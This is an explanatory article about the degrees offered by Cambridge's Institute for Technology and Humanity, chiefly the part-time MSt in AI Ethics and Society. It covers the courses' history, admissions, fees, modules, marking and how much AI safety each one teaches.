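# Education and training at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, including the Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society

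## What does the Institute for Technology and Humanity teach, and who runs it?

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute of the University of Cambridge. It opened in November 2023 and houses three research centres: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). Together the centres offer seven postgraduate degrees, four at master's level and three doctorates. Five are about artificial intelligence (AI), and the other two cover global catastrophes, with AI as one danger among several. The oldest degree, a part-time Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society, took its first students in 2021, two years before ITH opened.

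### Three centres in one institute

The University of Cambridge launched ITH on 21 November 2023. In that day's announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, ITH's first director, the philosopher Stephen Cave, said that earlier waves of technology had raised incomes and allowed more people to live. But the last industrial revolution, he said, also fuelled fascism, communism and colonial expansion, and produced the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere. He also warned that governments risk regulating technology that is already redundant unless researchers have some idea of what AI will be able to do in five or ten years.

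Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, gave a different reason for the merger. She said scientists and engineers had developed AI largely without people trained in the humanities and social sciences, and she wanted both groups in one institute. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) similarly describes the institute's mission as integrating insights from different disciplines, technologies and sectors.

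The University formed ITH by bringing together three established centres, and a good deal of their work has nothing to do with AI. Press coverage made ITH sound newer than it was. BBC News, in *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, reported that Cambridge had set up a new centre for AI and technology.

According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's home page, CFI explores the nature, ethics and impact of AI, and CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. When the institute launched, CSER's subjects included AI, engineered pandemics, climate change and super-volcanoes, and its director, the historian Matthew Connelly, was most worried about nuclear war. At CHIA, the technical centre, researchers build AI systems in fields such as machine learning, computer vision and robotics, and try to design them around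 the people who will use them. In 2023, one of its doctoral students, Aleesha Hamid, was working on "eye typing", which lets people with severe motor disabilities write by moving their gaze.

The centres kept their names and their own directors, and they run the teaching. The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) says it offers degrees "through its centres", and its study page lists each course under one of them. The MSt is the only course with a partner outside ITH. CFI runs it with the University's continuing education department, now called Professional and Continuing Education.

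ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of Cambridge's large groupings of faculties. Cave is now one of ITH's co-directors and also CFI's academic director, according to ITH's *Stephen Cave* page. ITH's *Academic staff* page for 2026 lists Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director and Sonja Amadae as CSER's director.

A research centre at Cambridge cannot create a degree alone. *Regulations for Examinations* (2024), published in the University's official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter, records that the General Board, which oversees teaching across the University, approved two of the master's courses, each on the recommendation of an established faculty's degree committee. CSER's course went through the Faculty of Philosophy, and CHIA's, a course in AI with a strong technical side, went through the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics. An interdisciplinary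 education committee for the arts and humanities approves dissertation topics on both courses.

Staff on temporary contracts do much of the day-to-day work. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024) advertised two fixed-term posts leading CSER's master's course. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Assistant Professorship in the policy or law of AI, data and algorithms* advertised another fixed-term post, whose holder would co-lead CFI's full-time master's course and develop its curriculum. The people leading these courses may therefore change as contracts end.

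### Master's degrees, doctorates and research jobs

ITH's centres teach only postgraduate students, who in Britain have normally completed a bachelor's degree, usually over three years. The centres offer three kinds of degree.

The MSt is a part-time master's degree for people who keep working while they study. Over two years, students on the AI Ethics and Society course attend four one-week teaching blocks in Cambridge and do the rest online.

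A Master of Philosophy (MPhil) need not be in philosophy. At many British universities it is a research degree one step below a doctorate, but at Cambridge it is more often a one-year master's course that combines seminars with supervised writing and ends in a dissertation. For 2027 entry, the University of Cambridge classes CSER's MPhil as half taught and half research. The full-time version runs for three terms, from October to early summer, and is listed as one year in the official rules and nine months on the admissions pages.

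A Doctor of Philosophy (PhD) student spends several years on one research project and writes it up as a thesis, with no compulsory taught courses or written papers. The thesis can be up to 80,000 words for the CFI and CSER doctorates. Two examiners read it and then question the student about it in person. Admission is initially provisional. For 2027 entry to CFI's PhD, for example, full-time students must pass a review in their third term, with a written report and an oral assessment, before the University of Cambridge registers them for the doctorate.

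A postdoctoral research post is a salaried, fixed-term job on a research project. The holder usually has a PhD already and gains no further qualification. A grant commonly pays the researcher, whereas students pay fees or find a scholarship to cover them. A typical example is CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, a 2026 vacancy funded by the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which continues CSER's research on global systemic and environmental risk. An admissions panel picks students for their promise and may take dozens in a year, while an employer fills one vacancy with someone who can already do the work.

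### The seven degrees and the order in which they appeared

In September 2026 the University of Cambridge listed seven ITH courses. The table orders them by first intake, as far as public records show.

| Degree | Centre | Full-time or part-time | Length | First intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSt in AI Ethics and Society | CFI, with Professional and Continuing Education | Part-time | 2 years | September 2021 |
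| MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | CFI | Full-time | 9 months | October 2023 at the latest; exact year unconfirmed |
| MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | Either | 9 months full-time, 21 months part-time | October 2025 |
| MPhil in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | Either | 9 months full-time, 21 months part-time | Planned for October 2025; arrival unconfirmed |
| PhD in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | Full-time; part-time unconfirmed | 3 years | Advertised for October 2025; arrival unconfirmed |
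| PhD in AI and Society | CFI | Either | About 3 years full-time (implied) | Probably October 2027; unconfirmed |
| PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | Either | 3–4 years full-time, up to 7 part-time | Probably October 2027; unconfirmed |

Some of the course lengths are from earlier admission rounds. The length of CSER's MPhil is from the University of Cambridge page for 2025 entry, and that of CHIA's MPhil is from CHIA's *MPhil in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 2026 entry. The three-year length of CHIA's PhD is from a 2025 listing on University Compare, a commercial course-search site. The only indication of the length of the PhD in AI and Society is that the first-year report must set out plans for the second and third years.

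The MSt first ran from 27 September 2021 to 30 June 2023, according to the University of Cambridge's course dates. When the university announced ITH in November 2023, it described the course as "now going into its fourth year". That count is one year too high, unless the writer was referring to the next round of applicants.

CFI's MPhil had students by October 2023, and they were probably the first. Maya Ganesh, who taught on the MSt, recommended a "new MPhil" to a mailing list of internet researchers in December 2022, and gave a funding deadline of 5 January, which fits a course starting the following October (Ganesh 2022). At the launch of ITH in November 2023, the University described the MPhil as having "just launched". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* includes comments from two 2023–24 students and none from earlier years.

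The launch announcement promised more master's and doctoral programmes, on the ethics of technology and on human-centred robotics. CSER and CHIA, which had no degrees of their own at that point, supplied the next three. The General Board's approval of their two MPhils appeared in the gazette on 31 July 2024, to take effect on 1 October 2025. A month later CHIA's *Launch of our new courses* (2024) announced CHIA's MPhil and PhD together. (None of the seven titles mentions robotics. CHIA's two courses come nearest.)

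CSER's MPhil opened on schedule in October 2025. In its staff recruitment notice, the University called it the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. This is the University's description of its own course, and it depends on treating existential risk studies as separate from older subjects such as disaster management or security studies. A few weeks before teaching began, CSER was still looking for people to supervise the students' research (*Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*). CHIA's MPhil had the same start date, and a job notice from CHIA (2024) also gave autumn 2025 as the planned first intake. The only sign that CHIA's PhD started in 2025 is the University Compare listing, which shows that the course was on offer but not whether anyone enrolled.

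The two newest PhDs were added within the past few months. ITH's study page, as stored in May 2026, listed five degrees, of which CHIA's was the only PhD. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, a directory entry last changed on 10 July 2026, lists the same five. By September, the University's list included PhDs in AI and Society and in Global Risk and Resilience. Applications for both opened on 9 September 2026, and the earliest start date for either is 1 October 2027. CSER's PhD also has start dates in January and April 2028, according to the University of Cambridge. These dates suggest that the first intake will be in October 2027, although the University nowhere describes it that way. Nearly three years before applications opened, the University's November 2023 launch announcement said that CFI was keen to establish a PhD "in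 the near future".

Doctoral research at the centres started before these degrees did. ITH's researchers can supervise PhD students who enrol through other Cambridge departments, and Hamid was a CHIA doctoral student before CHIA announced its own PhD. Someone who "did a PhD at CSER" may therefore hold a doctorate in a quite different subject.

The start dates also limit how much anyone can learn about the degrees from their graduates so far. Only the MSt and CFI's MPhil have run long enough for several year groups to have graduated and started work. The first full-time students on CSER's MPhil finished in summer 2026, and the first part-time students will not finish until 2027. The two newest doctorates will have no graduates before about 2030.

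### Ethics, governance and safety

AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in how people build and use AI, including whether a system treats people fairly and who is responsible when it fails. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that direct how AI is built and used. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The three overlap. For example, if a government makes companies test new models for dangerous abilities, the rule is governance, the testing is safety work, and deciding which harms are bad enough to block a release is partly a question of ethics.

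The degrees lean towards one or another of these, but their titles don't reliably show which, and none includes the word "safety". The MSt is mainly a course in ethics, judging by the outline for 2027 entry in University of Cambridge Professional and Continuing Education's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. One of its four taught modules is on governance, and safety is a single topic in the module on ethical and societal challenges. CFI's MPhil also has "ethics" in its title but ranges much more widely. CFI suggests several combinations of modules and essay topics, and one of them, "AI Safety & Governance", covers risk assessment, forecasting and the policy problems of the most advanced models.

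CFI's new PhD is closer to governance. The University of Cambridge lists its research areas as ethics, policy, law and the politics and economics of AI, and says students might study bodies such as government safety institutes. CSER students study AI as part of the wider study of catastrophe, alongside pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. The university says CSER's PhD students could graduate with a specialism in AI governance, depending on their project. CHIA's courses are for people who want to build AI. The university lists "responsible AI" as an area of research training on CHIA's PhD, along with social, creative and cognitive AI, and expects graduates to have a critical view of the governance and ethical problems their own systems may raise.

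## How does the part-time master's in AI Ethics and Society work?

Students on the two-year MSt take four modules, each with a week of teaching in Cambridge, and write a 15,000-word dissertation. The University of Cambridge classes the course as half taught and half research.

### How the course began

CFI and the University's continuing education department announced the MSt in December 2020. CFI leads the teaching and the department handles the administration. Applications closed in March 2021 and teaching started that September. The organisers had planned to take 25 students but enrolled 44 because so many good candidates applied, according to *Managing the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2022 article from Hughes Hall, the Cambridge college that hosted the first residential, or teaching week. Pandemic travel restrictions still applied, and a few students joined by video from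 Australia and the United States.

In its launch announcement, the University of Cambridge called the MSt the UK's first master's degree in the responsible use of AI. The college, Hughes Hall, called it the world's first degree in the ethical and societal implications of AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Master of Studies* describes it more vaguely as "first-of-its-kind". None of the three compares the course with any other degree, so the claims are hard to check. The University's claim is the narrowest, so it is the most likely to be true. Ganesh and Nyrup (2022), two of the course's teachers, don't claim it is the first in *Cultural Work in ‘AI Ethics and Society’ Pedagogy*. They call the MSt a "mid-stream" approach, between ethics teaching for undergraduates in subjects such as computer science and efforts to raise ethical concerns within large technology companies,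 start-ups and government.

At the launch, Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, argued that many of AI's risks, such as bias and injustice, were "much more immediate than a robot revolt", an idea he said everyone knew from films such as *Terminator*. The University gave the examples of an algorithm that marked down women applying for jobs and facial recognition systems that decide who is a potential criminal.

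This is an argument about timing. It is a good reason to train health administrators and HR managers, two of the groups the University hoped to attract, but it doesn't show that people are unlikely to lose control of AI, or that the harm would be small if they did. A year later Cave went further, telling Hughes Hall that many other risks were "far more immediate and dangerous", but he gave no evidence there that they were more dangerous.

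Cave also wanted the course to be practical. In an early 2021 interview with the magazine of the University of Cambridge's continuing education department, he said he hoped graduates would be able to go into an organisation, work out what problems its AI systems might cause and propose solutions, and that he did not want to "churn out technology naysayers".

Ganesh and Nyrup, who taught the first students, were more sceptical. They write that they encourage "agnosticism and ambivalence" rather than aiming to "train AI ethicists" or teach techniques for removing bias from algorithms. They regard much of AI ethics as business ethics that helps companies develop AI with little oversight. The launch announcement promised to address questions such as how to tell whether an AI product is trustworthy, so a manager who enrolled because of it might have expected firmer answers. Ganesh and Nyrup acknowledge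 that not all their students shared their ambivalence.

In 2022 the course won the award for "Best Course in AI" from CogX, a technology festival, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Applying for September 2027

Applications for 2027 entry opened on 9 September 2026 and will close on 25 February 2027. Applicants send a CV, their degree certificate and transcripts, and the names of two referees. Cambridge prefers academic referees but accepts employers if the applicant left education long ago.

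Applicants also submit three pieces of writing. The personal statement, of 500 to 600 words, covers their reasons for applying and their relevant experience. The dissertation proposal, of up to 500 words, outlines a topic they might research in the second year. It doesn't commit them to the topic, but the selectors use it in shortlisting and discuss it at interview. The writing sample, of up to 5,000 words, can be on any subject and need not be academic. For example, it can be a blog post or an internal report from work.

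The University of Cambridge normally expects a 2:1, the second-highest class of British honours degree, or a foreign equivalent. People without one can still apply if they have strong professional experience or have completed other higher-level study. All applicants must show commitment to "advancing the ethical use of AI in society". Those whose first language is not English also need a high score in an English test. For 2026 entry, the University required 7.5 out of 9 overall in IELTS.

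University of Cambridge Professional and Continuing Education plans to admit around 65 students and says it receives about four applications for each place, which would mean roughly 260 applications a year. The University of Cambridge gave the same two figures for 2026 entry, so they are probably rounded averages and can't be used to tell whether demand is rising. The course is more than twice the size its founders planned.

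The University will interview shortlisted applicants online from mid-March 2027 and make conditional offers from May. It will assess all applications for 2027 entry together after a single deadline, so applying early should bring no advantage. For 2026 entry there were two deadlines, and people who waited for the second competed for the remaining places. Students who get in join a Cambridge college and can say which they would prefer.

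### Two years of study

Students starting in 2027 must attend four residentials, in September 2027 and in January, April and September 2028. Each has about 40 hours of lectures, seminars and small-group teaching, for a total of around 160 hours. The last residential introduces the second year's taught module. Students from abroad come to Cambridge as visitors and must get the right immigration permission for each trip.

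Between residentials, students watch recorded lectures by guest speakers and join live online discussions every week or fortnight in term, usually on Fridays. For each assignment, they meet an academic adviser once in a group and once alone.

In the second year, students attend online dissertation workshops and have five supervisions of up to an hour each, in person or online. The course directors find the supervisors, who also comment on drafts. Five hours at most is not much individual teaching for a dissertation worth half the degree, so students need to be able to run a research project largely on their own.

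### What it costs

The first students, in 2021, paid £20,000 for the whole course at the home rate or £30,000 if they came from overseas, according to the University of Cambridge. For 2025 entry, the University charged £24,894 and £37,332, about 24% more.

The University gives the total fee for 2027 entry under "Course details" on its course page, and students can pay in instalments. Mastersportal's *AI Ethics and Society*, a page on a commercial course-search site, lists annual fees of £14,256 for home students and £21,380 for overseas students, or £28,512 and £42,760 over two years. The page gives no entry year for these figures, and elsewhere it lists £26,136 and £39,198 "per year", which are almost certainly two-year totals from an earlier round. The higher totals are therefore only a rough guide to the 2027 fee.

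Most of the University's financial help is for other courses. University of Cambridge's *Financial support* directs students to fee reductions, bursaries and outside funding such as student loans. The details are less encouraging:

- People on state benefits and state-school teachers can get 25% off, but only on online and weekend courses, according to University of Cambridge's *Concessions information*.
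- Cambridge alumni can get 10% off certificates, diplomas and short courses. The MSt is not on the list.
- University employees can get 25% off some courses that lead to a qualification. Exclusions apply, so staff would need to check whether the MSt qualifies.
- The bursaries in University of Cambridge's *New bursaries and expanded support to help more learners access Cambridge study* (2026) are for undergraduate courses and for courses that lead to no qualification.
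- CFI offers up to two partial studentships a year, but Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *CFI Funding* reserves them for applicants to its full-time MPhil.

In 2022 Hughes Hall reported hopes for bursaries that would attract a more diverse group to the MSt. None of the schemes above is reserved for the course, though some other part-time master's degrees at Cambridge have their own funds. For example, Mastersportal lists a need-based bursary of £13,760 for the MSt in Real Estate.

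Students also pay an £85 application fee, unless they qualify for a waiver, and cover their own travel, lodging and food during the residentials. Each of the four residentials runs from Monday to Friday, so a student who arrives on the Sunday evening needs about 20 nights' accommodation in total. An overseas student who goes home in between makes four return journeys, and a student whose employer gives no study leave would use 20 days of holiday within a year. Students on Cambridge's MSt in International Relations can rent college rooms at standard rates, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fees and Funding*. Students on the AI course may be able to as well, but the University doesn't promise it.

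### The four taught modules

The University lists learning outcomes for the MSt as a whole, though most of them clearly belong to one module.

**Module 1, The Nature and History of AI**, covers the technical basis of AI, its current uses and its history, including its links with computing and administration. Students also compare human, animal and artificial intelligence and learn how researchers measure each. By the end, they should be able to identify what current systems can do and what ethical problems their uses may raise.

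**Module 2, Ethical and Societal Challenges**, covers privacy, fairness, safety, accountability, and human dignity and autonomy. Students work from case studies and critical writing, and compare views from around the world. They should learn to evaluate the main problems and the existing arguments about them.

**Module 3, Governing AI**, covers what governments, companies and campaigners can do. Students compare AI policies worldwide, along with codes of practice and ethical principles. They also study methods of ethical impact assessment, or working out in advance whom a system might harm. They should be able to analyse the strengths and weaknesses of each approach.

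**Module 4, Theories and Methods**, introduces tools from established subjects such as philosophical ethics, the history and philosophy of science, literary and cultural studies, and the social and behavioural sciences. It also covers futures studies, a structured way of thinking about how events might unfold, and critical design, in which designers make objects to question how people use technology. Students must apply such methods to a problem raised by AI.

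Modules 3 and 4 were originally in the opposite order, with governance in the second year. According to the University of Cambridge, the order had changed by 2025 entry, so students now learn research methods shortly before they need them for the dissertation.

Apart from this change of order, the published topics for 2027 are almost word for word the same as those for 2021. Cave said in 2022 that the course would keep evolving because the field had "no established canon". It may well have evolved, since headings like "current AI policy initiatives worldwide" leave room for new material every year, but it is not possible to tell from the outline how far the reading lists and lectures have kept up with AI.

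Some early students used the coursework in their jobs. Their teachers Ganesh and Nyrup describe an employee of a large British retail bank who wrote an essay about algorithmic nudges, automated prompts that steer customers' choices. He then raised the issue with the bank's data protection team. When Ganesh and Nyrup wrote about him, he was looking for ways to work around the small advertising budget that had made the nudges necessary. Other students shared their essays with colleagues or set up reading groups at work, and complained that paywalls kept colleagues from reading the academic papers they recommended.

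### How much of it is about safety?

Very little of the master's published syllabus is about AI safety. The outline for 2027 entry has 22 topics across the four modules, counting each discipline in module 4 as one. Module 2 includes "safety" and the relationship between the near- and long-term challenges of AI. The measurement of intelligence in module 1 and foresight methods in module 4 could also be useful to someone interested in safety. The University of Cambridge's postgraduate admissions site also lists "prospects for international regulation" under module 3. No listed topic is explicitly about testing models for dangerous abilities or keeping advanced systems under human control.

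A count of headings is a crude measure, because one topic may take an hour and another a whole day. The early classes also included more discussion of long-term risk than the outline suggests. Ganesh and Nyrup say they treated the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) as a serious subject, along with AI consciousness and the rights of gig workers. Students can also choose a safety topic for the dissertation, if their supervisor agrees. A student who does could spend half of the assessed work on safety, while a classmate might do very little on it after module 2.

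### How the marking works

The four modules together count for half of the final grade, and the dissertation counts for the other half. The table shows how the grade is calculated for 2027 entry, using invented marks.

| Work | Length in words, or equivalent for modules | Weight | Invented mark | Contribution to final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 2,000 | 8% | 55 | 4.40 |
| Module 2 | 4,500 | 14% | 62 | 8.68 |
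| Module 3 | 4,500 | 14% | 64 | 8.96 |
| Module 4 | 4,500 | 14% | 67 | 9.38 |
| Dissertation | 15,000 | 50% | 70 | 35.00 |
| Total | 30,500 | 100% | | 66.42 |

The low first mark has little effect on the final grade. Another ten marks off module 1 would lower the final grade by 0.8, while ten marks off the dissertation would lower it by five. This weighting suits people who haven't written an essay for years, since they can do badly at first and recover.

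To go on to the dissertation, students must submit all the work for modules 1 to 4 and average at least 60. The student in the table has a simple average of 62 and qualifies despite the 55. In a close case, the method of averaging would matter. Marks of 50, 62, 62 and 62 have a simple average of 59 but an average of 60.08 when weighted by module. The University's course page doesn't specify the method. Examiners can also hold an oral examination on the dissertation and the field around it.

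For 2025 entry, the University specified an essay for every module. For 2026 and 2027 entry, it asks for the "equivalent of" the same number of words, and says assessment may include coursework, written and oral examinations, posters, presentations and projects. The weights and the length of the dissertation are the same as in 2021. On its course pages, the University doesn't explain the change or say whether students can choose the format.

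### A course for people who start from different places

The main limit of the MSt is that it's not a technical degree. Hughes Hall said in 2022 that students don't learn how to do machine learning. Module 1 includes the technical foundations of AI, but only as one of four topics, and it has the smallest weight of any module. A graduate should be able to discuss what an AI system does and how an organisation ought to use it, but nothing in the published course would teach them to build or test one.

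According to Cave, the first students worked in business, policy, technology, law and communications, and one was a professor of bioethics. Some had developed AI systems but hadn't written an essay in decades. The lawyers knew less about the technology but could think systematically about how to regulate it. The course had to give all of them a common set of skills, and advanced programming would have shut many of them out.

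Cave called this first group diverse and international, but Ganesh and Nyrup say the students came mainly from the UK, with a small number from other countries.

In 2022 the three course leaders were Ganesh, the historian of technology Jonnie Penn and the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Ganesh and Nyrup write that the leaders openly discussed their conflicting values and politics with students, and that their different academic backgrounds made it harder to choose readings and to set and mark essay questions. Students benefit from seeing experts disagree, but these differences could leave an engineer unsure what a good essay looks like, particularly when one teacher trained in analytical philosophy and another in media studies.

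The University named eight people on the course team for 2025 entry, with Penn and Shevlin still among them. Jedrzej Niklas, who studies law and the use of technology in public institutions, led the governance module. Inga Ulnicane, a political scientist, had written reports for the European Parliament and the European Commission. William Chan also worked as a data ethics consultant. The others were Garfield Benjamin, who studies technology and social inequality; Milena Ivanova, a philosopher of science; and Achim Rosemann, whose background is in anthropology and the governance of new technologies. None of their biographies describes a career in building AI systems or in technical safety research, though the University says experts in machine learning and computer science also contribute to the course.

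## What do the full-time master's degrees, doctorates and research posts offer?

CFI's full-time MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms probably covers more AI safety than the part-time MSt. CSER's MPhil covers global catastrophes of all kinds, and CHIA's is for people who already know some mathematics and programming. The three doctorates divide the subject in much the same way.

### CFI's nine-month MPhil

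Students entering in 2027 take one core module, which introduces the main ideas and debates in AI ethics, and at least four of eight electives. The list of electives changes every year. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also recommends a technical module on how machine-learning systems work.

The timetable is light. According to the University of Cambridge, the core module has 12 hours of seminars and each elective has six, so a student who takes the minimum gets 36 hours of teaching in the year. Students also present their dissertation research to each other in about 24 hours of seminars. Part-time MSt students get about 160 hours in their residentials. The full-time timetable leaves students time to read, write and attend CFI's research seminars and reading groups.

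Students write a 4,000-word essay in the autumn term, an 8,000-word essay in the second term and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words in the third. They have ten hours of one-to-one supervision over the year. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) wants original arguments or findings, not literature reviews. The dissertation is worth half of the final mark, and examiners also assess a presentation of work in progress. CFI's *Course Content* describes an earlier version of the course, in which students wrote three essays of up to 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 words before the dissertation.

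In class, students argue different sides of current controversies about AI. They also hold "anti-debates", where they try to reach the truth together and nobody wins. In simulations, they negotiate international rules for AI or deal with a crisis inside an organisation, then discuss what happened and why. Small teams research a question and present their findings. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says these classes develop skills that students can't pick up "alone at home with a chatbot".

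That is only partly convincing, because a chatbot can now argue the other side of a debate quite well. The better case for these classes is that students practise under pressure, in front of people they will see again next week. Half the marks also still depend on a dissertation, which a chatbot can help with a great deal.

### How a student would specialise in AI safety

CFI has no fixed tracks, but it gives three example "streams", including "AI Safety & Governance". Students choose their own electives and essay topics and can then list a stream on their CVs, so two graduates who list the same stream may have studied quite different things.

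Because no essay belongs to a particular module, a student could spend nearly the whole year's writing on safety. An invented example:

- In the autumn, she takes the core module, the technical module and an elective on evaluating AI systems, if CFI offers one that year. Her first essay asks whether a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability really lacks the ability.
- In the second term, she takes electives on safety and international governance. Her second essay is about how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreed limit on AI development.
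- In the third term, she writes her dissertation on what evidence a regulator should require before a company releases a new model.

All 24,000 words would be about safety and governance. An MSt student has that much choice only in the dissertation.

CFI also advertises much more safety teaching on the MPhil than on the MSt. One of the MPhil's nine topic areas is "AI Safety and Long-Term Risk", which includes alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), human oversight and catastrophic risk. Another is the evaluation of what AI systems can do, and two more cover governance and geopolitics. Students may also study "fast take-off", in which AI improves so quickly that institutions have little time to respond. On the MSt, safety is one of 22 listed topics. The short description of the MSt in the University of Cambridge's *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and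 Humanity* names privacy, surveillance, algorithmic bias and misinformation, among others, but not safety.

These are advertisements, though, and each elective is only six hours long, so a student who found two on safety would get 12 hours of teaching on it. The University of Cambridge is also more cautious than CFI. It says that the course "has covered" areas such as safety and evaluation, and that the choice of topics depends partly on which staff are available.

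The University of Cambridge published three comments from 2024 by members of the 2023–24 class. One student called the class "the inaugural group", so the course began in October 2023. Another praised the classes on evaluation but warned applicants that there was "not much taught content on legal or regulatory frameworks", which he thought was understandable because governments were still writing the rules. CFI now lists the EU's AI Act and international agreements among its topics, so it may have filled the gap. Because the University chose which comments to publish, this one criticism is probably more informative than the praise.

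### Catastrophic risk at CSER and technical training at CHIA

Students on the MPhil at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) start with "risk drivers", the possible causes of a global catastrophe. An earlier CSER outline, *Course Content*, listed five: AI, biosecurity, environmental change, natural catastrophes and nuclear security. Students also study "multipliers", conditions that make a catastrophe more likely or more severe. For example, if most countries bought their grain from a few exporters, a volcanic eruption that ruined harvests would do more damage.

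Many of these events have never happened, so researchers can't estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. Students therefore take eight hours of practical classes in futures methods. The earlier outline included horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new threats), building scenarios, and choosing policies that would work tolerably well in many possible futures.

Students also learn how policymaking works in practice and judge whether proposals for reducing risk are feasible and what their drawbacks are. The University of Cambridge says the course also covers the "pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in research, which is sensible because claims in this field can easily frighten people and are hard to disprove.

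AI is a fairly small part of the teaching. When CSER was looking for supervisors in 2025, it listed electives on health protection, biosecurity, governance and policy, disaster risk, nuclear security and AI technologies. The course suits someone who wants to compare AI with other dangers, or who hasn't yet decided which to work on.

CHIA's MPhil is the only one of the three that trains students to build AI systems. For 2027 entry, the University of Cambridge asks for a high 2:1 and "significant relevant preparation" in computing, mathematics and programming. Students can choose skills modules on technical and computational methods, and specialist modules in areas such as cognitive AI, health and responsible AI. The university says graduates should be able to implement AI systems themselves. None of the specialist areas has "safety" in its name, so a student who wants to do technical safety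 research might have to do most of it in the dissertation.

For 2026 entry, the University of Cambridge required students with weaker technical skills to take two skills modules as "conversion training", each with at least four hours of teaching. Eight hours won't teach anyone to program from scratch, so this training can only add to what students already know.

| | CFI, 2027 entry | CSER, 2027 entry | CHIA, 2026 entry |
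|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum teaching | 36 hours | 56 hours, including 8 on futures methods | 24 hours |
| Supervision | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours, some of it in groups |
| Work before the dissertation | Essays of 4,000 and 8,000 words; presentation | Two 5,000-word essays (20% each); 2,500-word futures essay (5%); presentation (5%) | Five modules (10% each), with an exam, essay, small project or presentation for each |
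| Dissertation | Up to 12,000 words (50%) | Up to 12,000 words (50%) | Up to 15,000 words (50%) |

CHIA's part-time students had to be free for two days a week.

### Getting a place on an MPhil and paying for it

Applicants to CFI's MPhil for 2027 entry should have a First, the top class of British honours degree, or explain why CFI should consider them without one. They send a statement of purpose, a 500-word research proposal and two pieces of writing of 2,500 to 5,000 words each, ideally on AI ethics. CSER's applicants also send two pieces of writing, but of 1,500 to 3,000 words, according to the University of Cambridge. Applicants to these two courses don't need to find a supervisor. CFI helps its students find supervisors during the course, and CSER's course leaders allocate them.

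The closing date for CFI's course is unclear. The University of Cambridge gives 8 December 2026 in its application instructions but 28 February 2027 elsewhere. The December date is safer because CFI also says December, and that is the funding deadline.

Full-time students have more funding available than those on the MSt, but not much. The University of Cambridge's *Spärck AI scholarship* describes a scheme that covers fees and living costs for British and overseas students. The scheme had about eight awards for six Cambridge MPhils in 2026/27, including those at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and CHIA but not CSER's. The University automatically considered everyone who applied by their course's funding deadline. CFI also offers partial studentships, for which it considers academic merit, financial need and the diversity of the class.

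One of CFI's first students wrote in 2024 that he was lucky to be able to fund the course, and that otherwise he would probably have chosen a more traditional career for financial security.

### From application to thesis on the three PhDs

An MPhil student who wants to stay for a doctorate has to apply like anyone else. According to the University of Cambridge, CSER applicants must find a supervisor who agrees to support their application before they submit it. CHIA applicants must check that a supervisor is willing and able to take new students, though the university warns that this doesn't guarantee a place. Both centres ask for a two-page research proposal with concrete goals for the first year. CHIA applicants must also describe their preparation in computing, mathematics and programming.

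CFI has the lowest formal entry standard of the three. The University of Cambridge asks for a good 2:1 and calls a master's degree "highly desirable", whereas CHIA normally expects a master's with distinction. Successful applicants may typically exceed CFI's minimum, but its first doctoral students have yet to arrive. Students who need a visa for CFI's PhD must also get clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, a government security check for some foreign students and researchers.

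How often students see a supervisor depends on the course. CFI promises at least two meetings a term, with more at the planning and writing-up stages, according to the University of Cambridge. For 2026 entry, CHIA's students could expect about 18 hours of individual supervision a year. CSER sets no number, but says meetings will be regular. Students on all three PhDs also have an academic adviser, and their supervisors report on their progress every term.

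For the first-year review, CSER's students hand in a thesis plan, a training record and 10,000 words of writing, which could be a draft chapter, according to the University of Cambridge. The university says CHIA's 2026 entrants write a report of up to 8,000 words and have further interviews in their sixth and ninth terms. Students who pass go on to the thesis and its oral examination.

| | AI and Society (CFI) | Global Risk and Resilience (CSER) | Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) |
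|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ethics, law, policy, politics and economics of AI | Catastrophic risks, including AI, climate, biosecurity and nuclear war | Technical AI research centred on people |
| Usual entry standard | Good 2:1; master's highly desirable | For Cambridge master's students, a pass in a research MPhil or a distinction in a taught one | Master's with distinction |
| Seminars | Seminars with students on the other two PhDs; no stated weekly requirement | Weekly work-in-progress seminar; a presentation each year | Weekly student seminar or lab meeting, plus an early-career series; a talk each year |
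| Thesis limit | 80,000 words | 80,000 words | 60,000 words |
| Closing date for October 2027 | 4 May 2027 | 8 December 2026 | 8 December 2026 |

CSER and CHIA will consider people with lower master's results if they have exceptional experience. CSER may also accept someone with a first-class bachelor's degree if they have such experience, according to the University of Cambridge.

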